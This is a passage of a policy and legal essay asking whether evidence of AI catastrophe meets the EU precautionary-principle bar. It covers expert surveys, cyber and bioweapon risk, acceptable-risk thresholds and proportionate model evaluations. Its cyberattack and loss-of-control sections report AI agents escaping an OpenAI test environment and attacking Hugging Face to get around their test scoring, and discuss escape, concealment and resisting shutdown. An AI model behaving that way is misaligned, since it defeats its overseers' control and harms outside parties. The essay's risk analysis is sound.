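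The fortified-food cases show that authorities need a scientific assessment of the product, not just a plausible mechanism of harm. The assessment could be incomplete, and authorities could sometimes extrapolate from similar uses, as in the spraying and antibiotics cases. Recent information also helped. The Commission acted within a week of the BSE announcement, and about four months after EFSA's findings on neonicotinoids.

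Disagreement among experts helped an authority when the experts disagreed about what the evidence showed. It did not help the woman in the collider case, because the minority experts had no evidence of danger and said only that nobody had disproved their theory. A government that relies on a minority view would therefore do well to explain the minority's positive reasons for it.

Garnett and Parsons studied how consistently EU institutions apply the precautionary principle, using eight pieces of legislation, three decisions by the Commission or the Council, and four court judgments. They rated three of the laws as strong applications of the principle, which restrict products on fairly little evidence, three as moderate and two as weak. The decisions and judgments were more consistent and mostly required firm evidence of harm. The clearest exception was the British government's parallel challenge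 to the beef ban, where the judges accepted less evidence because human lives were at stake. This resembles the German court's rule that a graver danger lowers the probability needed.

Garnett and Parsons's finding about the courts is tentative because it rests on only four judgments. They chose the cases at their own discretion and considered only disputes between member states and the EU, which left out challenges by companies such as Alpharma. The Commission's position prevailed in all four, so the pattern may partly reflect judges' willingness to trust EU institutions over national governments. Syngenta, which had joined Bayer in challenging the neonicotinoid restrictions before the General Court, funded the research.

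## Whether the evidence on AI catastrophe meets the legal bar

People who warn of an AI catastrophe may mean a large cyberattack, a biological weapon, a system that escapes human control, or human extinction. The evidence for these harms differs a lot. An authority that relies on precaution must identify the harm before it evaluates the risk, which Norway failed to do in the cornflakes case. An authority regulating AI therefore could not ask a court to accept "AI risk" as a single danger. For each harm, it would need a plausible account of how the harm could happen, scientific data that adequately support the account, and as thorough an assessment as the circumstances allow.

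The evidence on AI catastrophe would not need to include a probability to meet the legal bar. Nobody had calculated the odds of harm from bacitracin zinc, and the judges did not ask for them. But the public debate about AI has concentrated on probabilities, especially the figure of 10%.

### Where the 10% comes from

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

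The group asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania pointed out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concluded that the field could not agree on anything. AI Impacts cautioned that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the six venues.

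*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in May and June 2026 from a standing panel that includes AI experts. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert's estimates rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

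*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. If nothing changed, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Even with pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and a combined category for weapons and cyberattacks.

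Current and former employees of AI companies have given higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites two more estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together.

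Irving also appears in interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, published by the non-profit Palisade Research. The Czech technology site Smartmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that Palisade concedes the sample is not representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

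Several of these figures are close to 10%, but the people who gave them were answering different questions.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period and conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, reported by Portfolio | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No end date | Median 10% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | By 2100, if progress is rapid | Median 10% |
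| Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030, business as usual | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Evan Hubinger, reported by the Los Angeles Times | Human extinction | Within the next decade | Over 10% |

A regulator who cited these figures together as a consensus would be easy to discredit in court. More answers to the same question would not necessarily help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models probably learned from text that discusses the earlier surveys, so their agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

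### Whether opinion counts as scientific data

One argument for using the surveys is that the Commission advises taking credible minority views in science into account. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, so this is not a fringe view among researchers.

The answers also don't seem to come mainly from campaigners. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey's lead researcher says the invitation called the topic "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part so that those with little interest in the subject would also reply. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group.

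This result suggests that worried people did not inflate the figure, but also that having thought about the question made little difference to the typical answer. AI Impacts accepts that there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable. It argues that any policy on AI rests on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is deciding.

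Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. People can usually justify a probability by counting similar past events or by deriving it from a tested theory, but neither is possible here. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which leaves society time to respond.

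Research on forecasting supports their point about reliability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, notes that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, so it is hard to check how well calibrated they are. Their answers also change with the wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey could not fully explain the gap. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its extinction question.

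Estimates can also move a long way when different people answer a slightly different question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public event at Harvard where the organisers adapted the same question for their audience. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. This result cannot be compared directly with the 5% from AI researchers in 2023, because the audience had chosen to attend and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

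A survey of this kind gives a regulator data about what researchers believe, which is only indirect evidence of what AI does. The British advisers in the beef case also gave an opinion, but they were interpreting an illness that doctors had already found in patients. In the antibiotics case, the experts had to explain their reasoning and the judges could question them about it, whereas a survey answer of "10%" includes no reasons for a judge to examine.

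Courts would therefore probably accept the surveys as support for other evidence, but not as a substitute for it. A regulator could use them to show that the concern is widespread among qualified people. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is somewhat more useful, because its members explain their forecasts in writing. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would increase the risk by giving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one happened.

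Opinion is better evidence of how much risk people will accept, which is a political question. A majority of the national security professionals surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) estimated that the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

### Large cyberattacks

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got out of an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to investigate. Smartmania reports that the two organisations found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the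 test scored them and to get around it.

This is much better evidence than the Council had against bacitracin zinc. A regulator would not have to infer from another product that AI agents can attack a real company. It would also have an investigation by outside specialists, although OpenAI had invited them, and a company challenging a measure might ask how much they were able to see. It remains uncertain whether agents could do far greater damage, for example by shutting down hospitals or a power grid.

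Forecasters think serious harm is likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The 62% covers all of these causes together, so a regulator who used it as the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack would overstate the evidence.

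Figures on ordinary cybercrime are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, but this does not show how much of the increase AI caused. The median expert forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many of the forecasters expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised scam messages, to drive the losses. Thousands of separate frauds, though serious, call for different measures from a single attack that disables essential services.

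Developers and governments have also treated some models as dangerous. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A court in the EU would not accept these decisions as proof of the risk, for much the same reason that EU judges did not let the Council rely on a committee of government officials for scientific advice. A regulator would need the results of the tests that led to the decisions.

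The evidence on large cyberattacks would probably meet the legal bar, and more easily than the evidence on any of the other three harms. An authority would have the strongest case if it described the harm as a threat to people's health, for example through an attack on hospitals or water supplies, because financial loss alone fits the precautionary principle less well. It would also have to show that the model it wanted to regulate had abilities similar to those of the agents in the July incident.

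Its case would weaken if independent testers found that the agents had succeeded only because security was unusually poor, or that current safeguards reliably stopped similar attacks. Repeated tests in which models broke into well-defended networks without help would strengthen it.

### Biological weapons

Scientists agree that a pathogen can kill large numbers of people, but they are less certain how much an AI model would help someone make one. Biological weapons are closer to the German nuclear power cases than to the collider complaint, because the danger is known and the uncertainty is about who could obtain them.

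For a model to contribute to a biological attack, it would have to give accurate instructions, the user would have to carry them out in a laboratory, and the resulting pathogen would have to survive and spread. Evidence for one of these steps doesn't establish the next. A model that answers difficult questions about viruses may still be of little use to a person who has never grown cells in a laboratory.

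The Los Angeles Times reports that AI has already helped scientists design new viruses. Because those scientists had training and laboratories, this is stronger evidence that AI could help people who already have some of the necessary skills than that it could help an amateur with a laptop. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, told the BBC that AI would "be able to design very nasty viruses", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. He was predicting what future systems would do and did not present test results.

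The surveys show that many experts share the concern but reveal little about its basis. In the latest AI Impacts survey, around 70% of researchers found it substantially or extremely concerning that AI might give dangerous groups powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel mentioned deliberate weaponisation as the likely cause of a major harm event less often than infrastructure errors, cyberattacks or military systems. The Delphi study grouped weapons with cyberattacks, so a regulator could not tell from its headline result how worried the experts were about biological threats.

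Controlled trials would help most. Researchers can ask people without laboratory training to perform the steps needed to work with a harmless virus, give some an AI model and others only the internet, and compare how many succeed. Even then a court would have to accept some extrapolation, because nobody can ethically test whether volunteers can make a real weapon. A trial also covers only the models available at the time, and a later model might help untrained people much more, just as one antibiotic might cause resistance where another did not.

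This evidence would probably meet the legal bar too, but by a smaller margin, and only if the authority had assessed the models it wanted to regulate. The explanation of the harm fits established biology, and researchers can test most of its stages independently. A measure aimed at the help models give trained people would be easier to defend than one based on the claim that anybody could make a weapon at home. The case would be considerably weaker if several well-designed trials found that current models gave no meaningful advantage over the internet, and much stronger if models gave a clear advantage at the hardest laboratory steps.

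### Loss of control over AI systems

The July incident is evidence that AI systems can escape their limits for a few hours, but not that they can do so permanently, in a way people can no longer reverse. The agents left the environment OpenAI had confined them to, and hundreds of them cooperated in an attack that was not part of the test. But they were trying to get a better test result, and people could investigate them afterwards, so the incident does not show that agents would try to take power or that they could keep it.

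Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But in the latest AI Impacts survey, fewer than half of researchers considered powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 83% for AI that spreads false information.

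A smaller poll suggests that researchers take the idea seriously but don't agree on it. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% said very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. These percentages are rough because the sample is small.

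Self-improvement matters to the argument because a system that made itself much more capable might become harder to control. Klainerman cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, some of which make it better at making further changes. He adds that such results do not show that general intelligence can keep accelerating by itself. This is a reasonable reading, because researchers have demonstrated only part of the feared process.

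Precise-looking estimates of this risk can rest on very little evidence. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a company that divides its computing power between customers, better models and safety research. He calculates the probability of an irreversible loss of control as 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H*, the cumulative hazard, adds up the danger in each month. A 75% probability therefore corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

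The 75% is a judgement rather than a measurement. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a period of about 18 months in which AI advances at full speed. If the group had said 10%, the cumulative hazard would have been about 0.11, roughly a thirteenth as large. Gan is open about using the group's judgements. His paper is useful for comparing policies under stated assumptions, but a regulator could not cite its results as evidence that the danger exists.

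Gan's model also separates the danger of using a capable AI model from the danger of training a stronger one. The July incident is evidence of the first danger. Evidence of the second is harder to obtain because nobody has built the stronger model yet. A regulator would have to reason from earlier models, as the Council reasoned from other antibiotics, and explain why the same behaviour would continue or worsen as models became more capable.

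The risk that an AI system will act outside its limits and cause serious harm would probably meet the legal bar, because something similar has already happened. The risk of permanent loss of control is much less certain to meet it. A court might accept that risk if the regulator had an independent scientific assessment that explained each step from the July incident to a system that people could not stop. The judges could regard disagreement between experts as genuine uncertainty, because both sides would be arguing about observed behaviour. A bare statement that experts are worried would probably not be enough.

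More evidence could settle the question either way. The case for meeting the legal bar would be stronger if successive models broke out of controlled tests more often, hid what they were doing, or resisted attempts to shut them down, especially after developers had trained them not to. If investigators traced the July attack to a fault in one test, and better-designed tests of stronger models produced nothing similar, the risk of permanent loss of control would look more like conjecture.

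### Human extinction

Extinction is the hardest of the four harms to support, because an argument for it has to explain what would kill the people who survived the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point by distinguishing collapse from extinction. People live all over the world, and some depend much less than others on electricity, trade and government, so many could survive a disaster that destroyed the world's institutions.

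Some warnings give reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and cannot inspect what the systems intend to do. A system that could rewrite itself might then abandon the goals its developers gave it. This explains why an AI system might become hostile or indifferent to people, but it does not by itself explain how the system would kill everyone.

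Hinton suggested that an AI system could get rid of people through viruses, cyberattacks or manipulation, and said there were "countless other ways" it could do so. He said "nobody knows how to estimate" the probability, but considered 10% within a decade not unreasonable. An authority would find it hard to assess methods he did not specify, and a company could answer that nobody had described a mechanism scientists could examine.

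The collider complaint failed partly for this reason, but a case about AI would differ. The woman's account conflicted with established physics, whereas no accepted scientific theory rules out AI systems more capable than people. A regulator would also have an easier task than she did, because it would be defending its own decision to act. It would still need a substantiated warning, however grave the danger.

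On this evidence, the claim that AI could cause human extinction would probably not meet the legal bar by itself. The experts' estimates vary too widely and rest on too little that a court could examine, and the step from a very large disaster to the death of every person remains mostly speculative. An authority often won't need the claim, because it can act on cyberattacks, biological weapons or systems that escape control without proving extinction. It would need the claim mainly to justify a measure that those lesser harms could not support.

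The assessment would change most if there were a credible scientific account of the final step, explaining how an AI system could reach isolated populations and why they could not adapt, in enough detail for biologists, engineers and security specialists to test. Stronger evidence that people could permanently lose control of an AI system would also strengthen the case, because a system that people could still switch off would have much less time to kill everyone. A higher median in the next survey would add little unless the respondents also explained why they had changed their minds.

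## Choosing how much risk is acceptable

An authority that has shown an AI risk to be more than conjecture still has to decide how much of that risk people should bear. Until it does, nobody can say whether a measure goes too far. Suppose, using invented figures, that experts agreed on the yearly chance of an AI disaster: 1 in 1,000 under present rules, 1 in 10,000 if developers had to add safeguards, and 1 in 100,000 if they also needed a licence before training. An authority that accepted a risk of 1 in 5,000 could require the safeguards but not the licence, because the safeguards would already meet its aim and the licence would go further than necessary, while one that accepted only 1 in 50,000 could require the licence as well. The two authorities would agree about the risk and the effect of each measure, but disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

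### The critical probability threshold

In the Alpharma case, the Court of First Instance said that an authority must keep two tasks separate. Scientific advisers assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. The authority decides what level of protection is right for society and uses it to set a "critical probability threshold", above which it must act even though the science is uncertain. The scientific assessment must then show whether the risk has crossed that threshold, so the authority has to set it first.

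The judges described setting the threshold for acceptable risk as defining a political objective. The political nature of this choice matters most when the risk falls on people who do not profit from it.

The authority cannot demand zero risk. It must aim for a high level of health protection, though not necessarily the highest technically possible. It may consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm would be, whether it might appear only after a delay, and how concrete the danger looks given current knowledge.

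A permanent loss of control of AI would be irreversible, which argues for a very low threshold for acceptable risk, but there is weaker evidence for it than for large cyberattacks. An authority could reasonably set a different threshold for each harm. Delay also matters. The European Commission noted that people can reduce a risk whose effects appear later only at the time of exposure. For example, once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and an authority that waits for harm to appear cannot take them back.

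The Council never set a numerical probability for antibiotics. Its policy against using the same antibiotics in farming and medicine still worked as a level of protection, because it determined which drugs had to be withdrawn and which could stay in use. In a dispute over growth hormones, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body similarly rejected the idea that a risk assessment must be quantitative and establish a minimum degree of risk.

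### Limits in other industries

Some regulators publish numbers for acceptable risk. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three groups in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It normally rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits. People may run tolerable risks for the sake of the benefits if those responsible keep the risks as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly acceptable risks usually need no further action.

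HSE based its limit for accidents with many deaths on a political judgement about industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames. In the 1970s and 1980s, investigators studied the danger the installations posed to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, is stricter about accidents that kill many people. The ONR limits below come from a 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The last row comes from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large airliners.

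| Regulator | Event | Highest tolerable frequency | Little or no further action below |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public from a risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| HSE | Accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | No figure |
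| ONR (draft) | Radiation from accidents at one site kills 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| FAA | One type of system failure kills two or more people | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | No figure |

The aviation figure looks far stricter than the others, partly because it covers one hour and one type of failure. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators start from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. They assume that about 100 different failures could cause a fatal accident, and so allow each a hundredth of the total. An aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year at the overall limit would have roughly a 1 in 3,300 chance of such an accident each year, which is not far from HSE's limit for a major industrial site.

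None of these regulators relies on its numbers alone. HSE says its limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better than they require. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, which is below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action on safety checks because some landlords were endangering tenants to avoid a small cost.

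### What these limits would mean for AI

The Commission's consistency criterion is a reason to compare AI with these industries. British and American safety guidelines would not bind an EU legislature, and the criterion applies to measures, not numerical limits. But a legislature would have to explain why it tolerated a risk from AI that regulators refuse to tolerate from a chemical plant.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a fairly low estimate, a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050, assuming slow AI progress. That averages about 1 in 2,400 a year, twice the frequency at which HSE considers an accident with 50 deaths intolerable. The estimate is an opinion, and it covers all AI worldwide while HSE's limit covers one site, so the comparison does not show that any particular model is too dangerous. It does suggest that the risk from the whole industry should have a stated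 limit.

Applying a limit to much larger disasters requires further choices. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, HSE's limit would become 1 in 100 million a year for an accident that killed a million people, and ONR's would become 1 in a billion. A society that especially feared disasters it could not recover from might want the frequency to fall faster. HSE also warns that its limit for multiple deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crowd crush, and AI differs from those installations even more.

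The authority would also have to say whether its limit covered a model, a company or the industry. If ten companies could each run a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the total would be about 1 in 10,000. An AI regulator could set a limit for the industry and divide it up, as in aviation. It would also need a rule about time. Under ONR's draft, a nuclear operator cannot justify a dangerous period merely because it is short, or by averaging the risk over a longer one. Without such a rule, a developer could make a risky three-month training run look safe by averaging its risk over ten years.

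The largest difficulty is proof, because no existing test could show that a new AI model has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe. Even for aircraft, the FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as showing that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. If developers had to prove that they met such a limit, it would in effect ban every advanced model, including the safe ones, and would come close to the zero-risk aim that EU judges reject.

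Regulators have found ways around this. The FAA combines its number with a design rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. An AI regulator could similarly require that no single safeguard's failure be enough to let a model cause mass deaths, and testers could check this by switching off safeguards one at a time. For many workplace chemicals, HSE lacks the data to link a given exposure to a probability of illness, so it limits the exposure instead.

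HSE has also supported bans where it found no control it trusted. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was very difficult to control and the effects were severe. HSE stresses that such cases are rare. An authority seeking to ban large training runs on the same ground would have to show that the available safeguards could not reliably bring the risk below its limit.

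### Who sets the level for AI now

Companies largely decide for themselves how much risk from the most advanced models is acceptable. Under the EU's Code of Practice, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, each signatory writes its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or people get around its safeguards. It may develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable by these criteria.

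Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may do so in words. The Code's examples include "unlikely" combined with "high" impact, and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, with the figures left blank. One company could therefore accept a risk that another would refuse, and both could comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts this but sees an advantage in fixing the tiers beforehand, because a company then cannot relax its standards when it wants to release a model.

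That protection is limited because signatories may revise their frameworks. They must record what they changed and why, and within five business days give the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company under commercial pressure could still raise a threshold shortly before a model reached it.

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, developers usually compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. A template framework from METR (2025), based partly on the Code and on a Californian transparency law, goes somewhat further. Developers who follow it compare their risk assessment with the tiers and then check whether their safeguards are strong enough for the risk they measured.

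Testers can check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as helping an untrained person to grow a virus, while an estimate of the yearly probability of an engineered epidemic would rest mostly on opinion. But a capability threshold does not show how much risk the public is being asked to bear. Two companies with the same threshold could expose the public to very different risks, because the chance of harm also depends on how many people can use the model, how many of them want to cause harm, and how well the safeguards hold.

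Nuclear operators also choose their own risk measures and need not adopt ONR's, but ONR's inspectors then compare the results with limits that ONR has set. The AI Office receives a company's criteria and its reasons for them, but the Code gives it no public limit to compare them with. This fits badly with the Alpharma judgment, which reserves the choice of an acceptable risk to public authorities. A company can supply much of the evidence, as makers of medicines do, but a legislature that relies on the precautionary principle has to state its own level of protection.

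### When the level is vague or keeps moving

The AI Act's "high level of protection" is a legitimate aim, but almost any measure can be made to fit it. In the invented example at the start of this section, an authority that wanted the licence could say that a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster plainly falls short of a high level of protection. A company could reply that the safeguards plainly provide one, because they cut the risk by nine-tenths. Each would be choosing the level to suit the measure it preferred, and a judge would have no way to tell which was right.

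A vague aim favours the heaviest measures if people read it as reducing the risk as far as possible. A ban then almost always passes the necessity test, because milder measures leave some risk that it would remove. If people read the aim as reducing the risk by any amount, a disclosure duty that reduces it a little is enough, and nothing stronger is ever necessary.

Changing the level of protection over time causes the same trouble. An authority could approve a model, see it pass every test, and then say it had wanted more protection all along. A legislature may legitimately tighten its standards, because tolerance of risk, as HSE notes, varies between societies and between peace and war. But it should give a reason that does not depend on the particular product, such as new evidence of harm or wider use of the technology, and apply the new level to comparable products.

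Courts would not necessarily catch these problems, because it is hard to show that a measure is manifestly inappropriate to an aim that nobody has defined. The legislature would have to take most of the responsibility for preventing them.

A usable level of protection for AI would specify the harm, the people at risk and the period, and would make clear which models fail to meet it. It need not include a probability. For example, a legislature might decide that no company may offer a model that gives people without laboratory training substantial help making a pathogen that could start an epidemic, unless independent testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. A company could then contest a restriction with test results, and a regulator who wanted tighter restrictions would first have to defend a stricter level of protection in public.

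## Testing whether a measure works and whether a milder one would do

Once an authority has stated how much risk people should bear, it can compare the available measures against that level. It can do so in four steps:

1. List the alternatives, including combinations of milder measures and whatever companies already do voluntarily.
2. Estimate how much each would reduce the risk and how heavy its burden would be.
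3. Discard those that would not achieve the level of protection.
4. Choose the least restrictive of the rest.

A measure discarded at the third step may still be suitable, but a company can't cite it to argue that a stronger one was unnecessary.

The second step is the hardest. Where nobody has tried a measure, an authority can ask experts. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes a survey that asked experts how much each of a list of safety measures would reduce each systemic risk. They could answer that they didn't know, or that the science was too immature for the measure to be feasible. The experts had to assume that the law required the measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. An authority would therefore have to lower their estimates to allow for poor execution and weak enforcement.

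People often make the mistake of comparing a measure with nothing instead of with the next milder measure. In the invented example from the previous section, a licence seems to cut the yearly risk of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. But safeguards alone would cut it to 1 in 10,000, so only about a tenth of the reduction counts in favour of the licence. The opposite mistake is to assume without evidence that a milder measure would work equally well, as Alpharma did when it proposed a gradual withdrawal of its antibiotic. People on both sides also compare their preferred measure at its best with the other side's measure as it works in practice. Supporters of a pause may assume that every company would obey it, and supporters of safeguards may assume that the safeguards would have no gaps.

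### How to choose between tests of an AI model

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, 2026), Mougan, Morlock and colleagues applied the three-step test to the evaluations that developers must run on their most advanced models. They concluded that regulators have no clear scientific method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. The article grew out of workshops held by the EU's AI Office. Nine of the 22 authors work there, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

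They consider an evaluation suitable if it gives enough information about the risk it is meant to assess. They proposed four criteria, which an evaluation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Realistic:** it reflects real conditions. A hacking test should include incomplete information and human behaviour, for example.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in what models can do. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, reveals little.
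- **Specific:** it measures abilities that matter for the harm in question, such as a step in an attack.
- **Rigorous:** it follows the science of measurement, so that its results are valid and reliable.

To decide whether an evaluation is necessary, the regulator compares its burden with that of other evaluations that are at least as informative. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and how much it intrudes on the company, such as by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. It is harder to compare how informative tests are, because one may reveal more about one aspect of a risk and less about another. Mougan and colleagues suggest measuring several aspects separately and allowing for uncertainty in the results. If the remaining differences are negligible, the regulator can treat the tests as equally effective, and only the least burdensome is necessary.

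They illustrate this with a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each testing method is a curve, because evaluators can run it with more or fewer tasks, and each point on the curve is one possible evaluation. The evaluations that no other evaluation beats on both burden and effectiveness form a frontier. Suppose, with invented prices, that one test costs €10,000 and gives a little information, a second costs €50,000 and gives much more, and a third costs €80,000 but gives less than the second. The first two are on the frontier, but the third is not, because the second is cheaper and more informative.

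Mougan and colleagues would call both of those tests necessary, each for the amount of information it gives, and leave the choice between them to the balancing step. The necessity step therefore rules out fewer tests than it does when an authority has already fixed its level of protection. If the authority had decided it needed at least as much information as the second test provides, only the second would pass. Without that decision, the frontier can be used to rule out wasteful tests, but not to determine how much testing is enough.

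At the balancing stage, the regulator weighs the information against the burden, given the latest estimate of the model's risk and how confident people are in it. The regulator also considers the company's size and whether the company caused the difficulty itself.

### Three tests of hacking ability

The article's case study is about a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Mougan and colleagues compared three existing tests in which a model works through tasks in a controlled environment.

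| Test | What it offers | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to the code that contains an artificial flaw. A failure is informative, but a success is only a weak sign of danger | Low |
| BountyBench | Resembles the work of security experts, with a wider range of tasks, so that evaluators can see where a model fails | Higher, since evaluators must set up and run several systems |
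| CyberGym | Uses a larger and more varied set of flaws, which makes the results more realistic and statistically stronger | Apparently the highest |

Each of the three tests provides a level of information that neither of the others can provide more cheaply. Mougan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the cheapest. A model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so the regulator can stop there. If the result is inconclusive, if the model does so well that the test no longer measures anything, or if other signs of danger appear, the regulator moves on to more realistic and expensive tests until it has enough confidence in its estimate of the risk. They argue that this reconciles proportionality with precaution, because the burden rises only when there is a reason for it, and the need for adequate confidence is a reason to continue testing.

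The case study is an illustration and includes no measured costs or scores. Mougan and colleagues accept that researchers still have to work out the minimum information a suitable test must give, how to tell when two tests are equally effective, and how to make good tests cheaper.

Starting with quick tests works best for weaker models, because the most capable ones may pass them all, and more expensive tests may not settle the question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the company's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. A regulator in this position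 can't show that the milder measure is enough, and has to decide how to act while uncertain.

### Applying the comparison to the six measures

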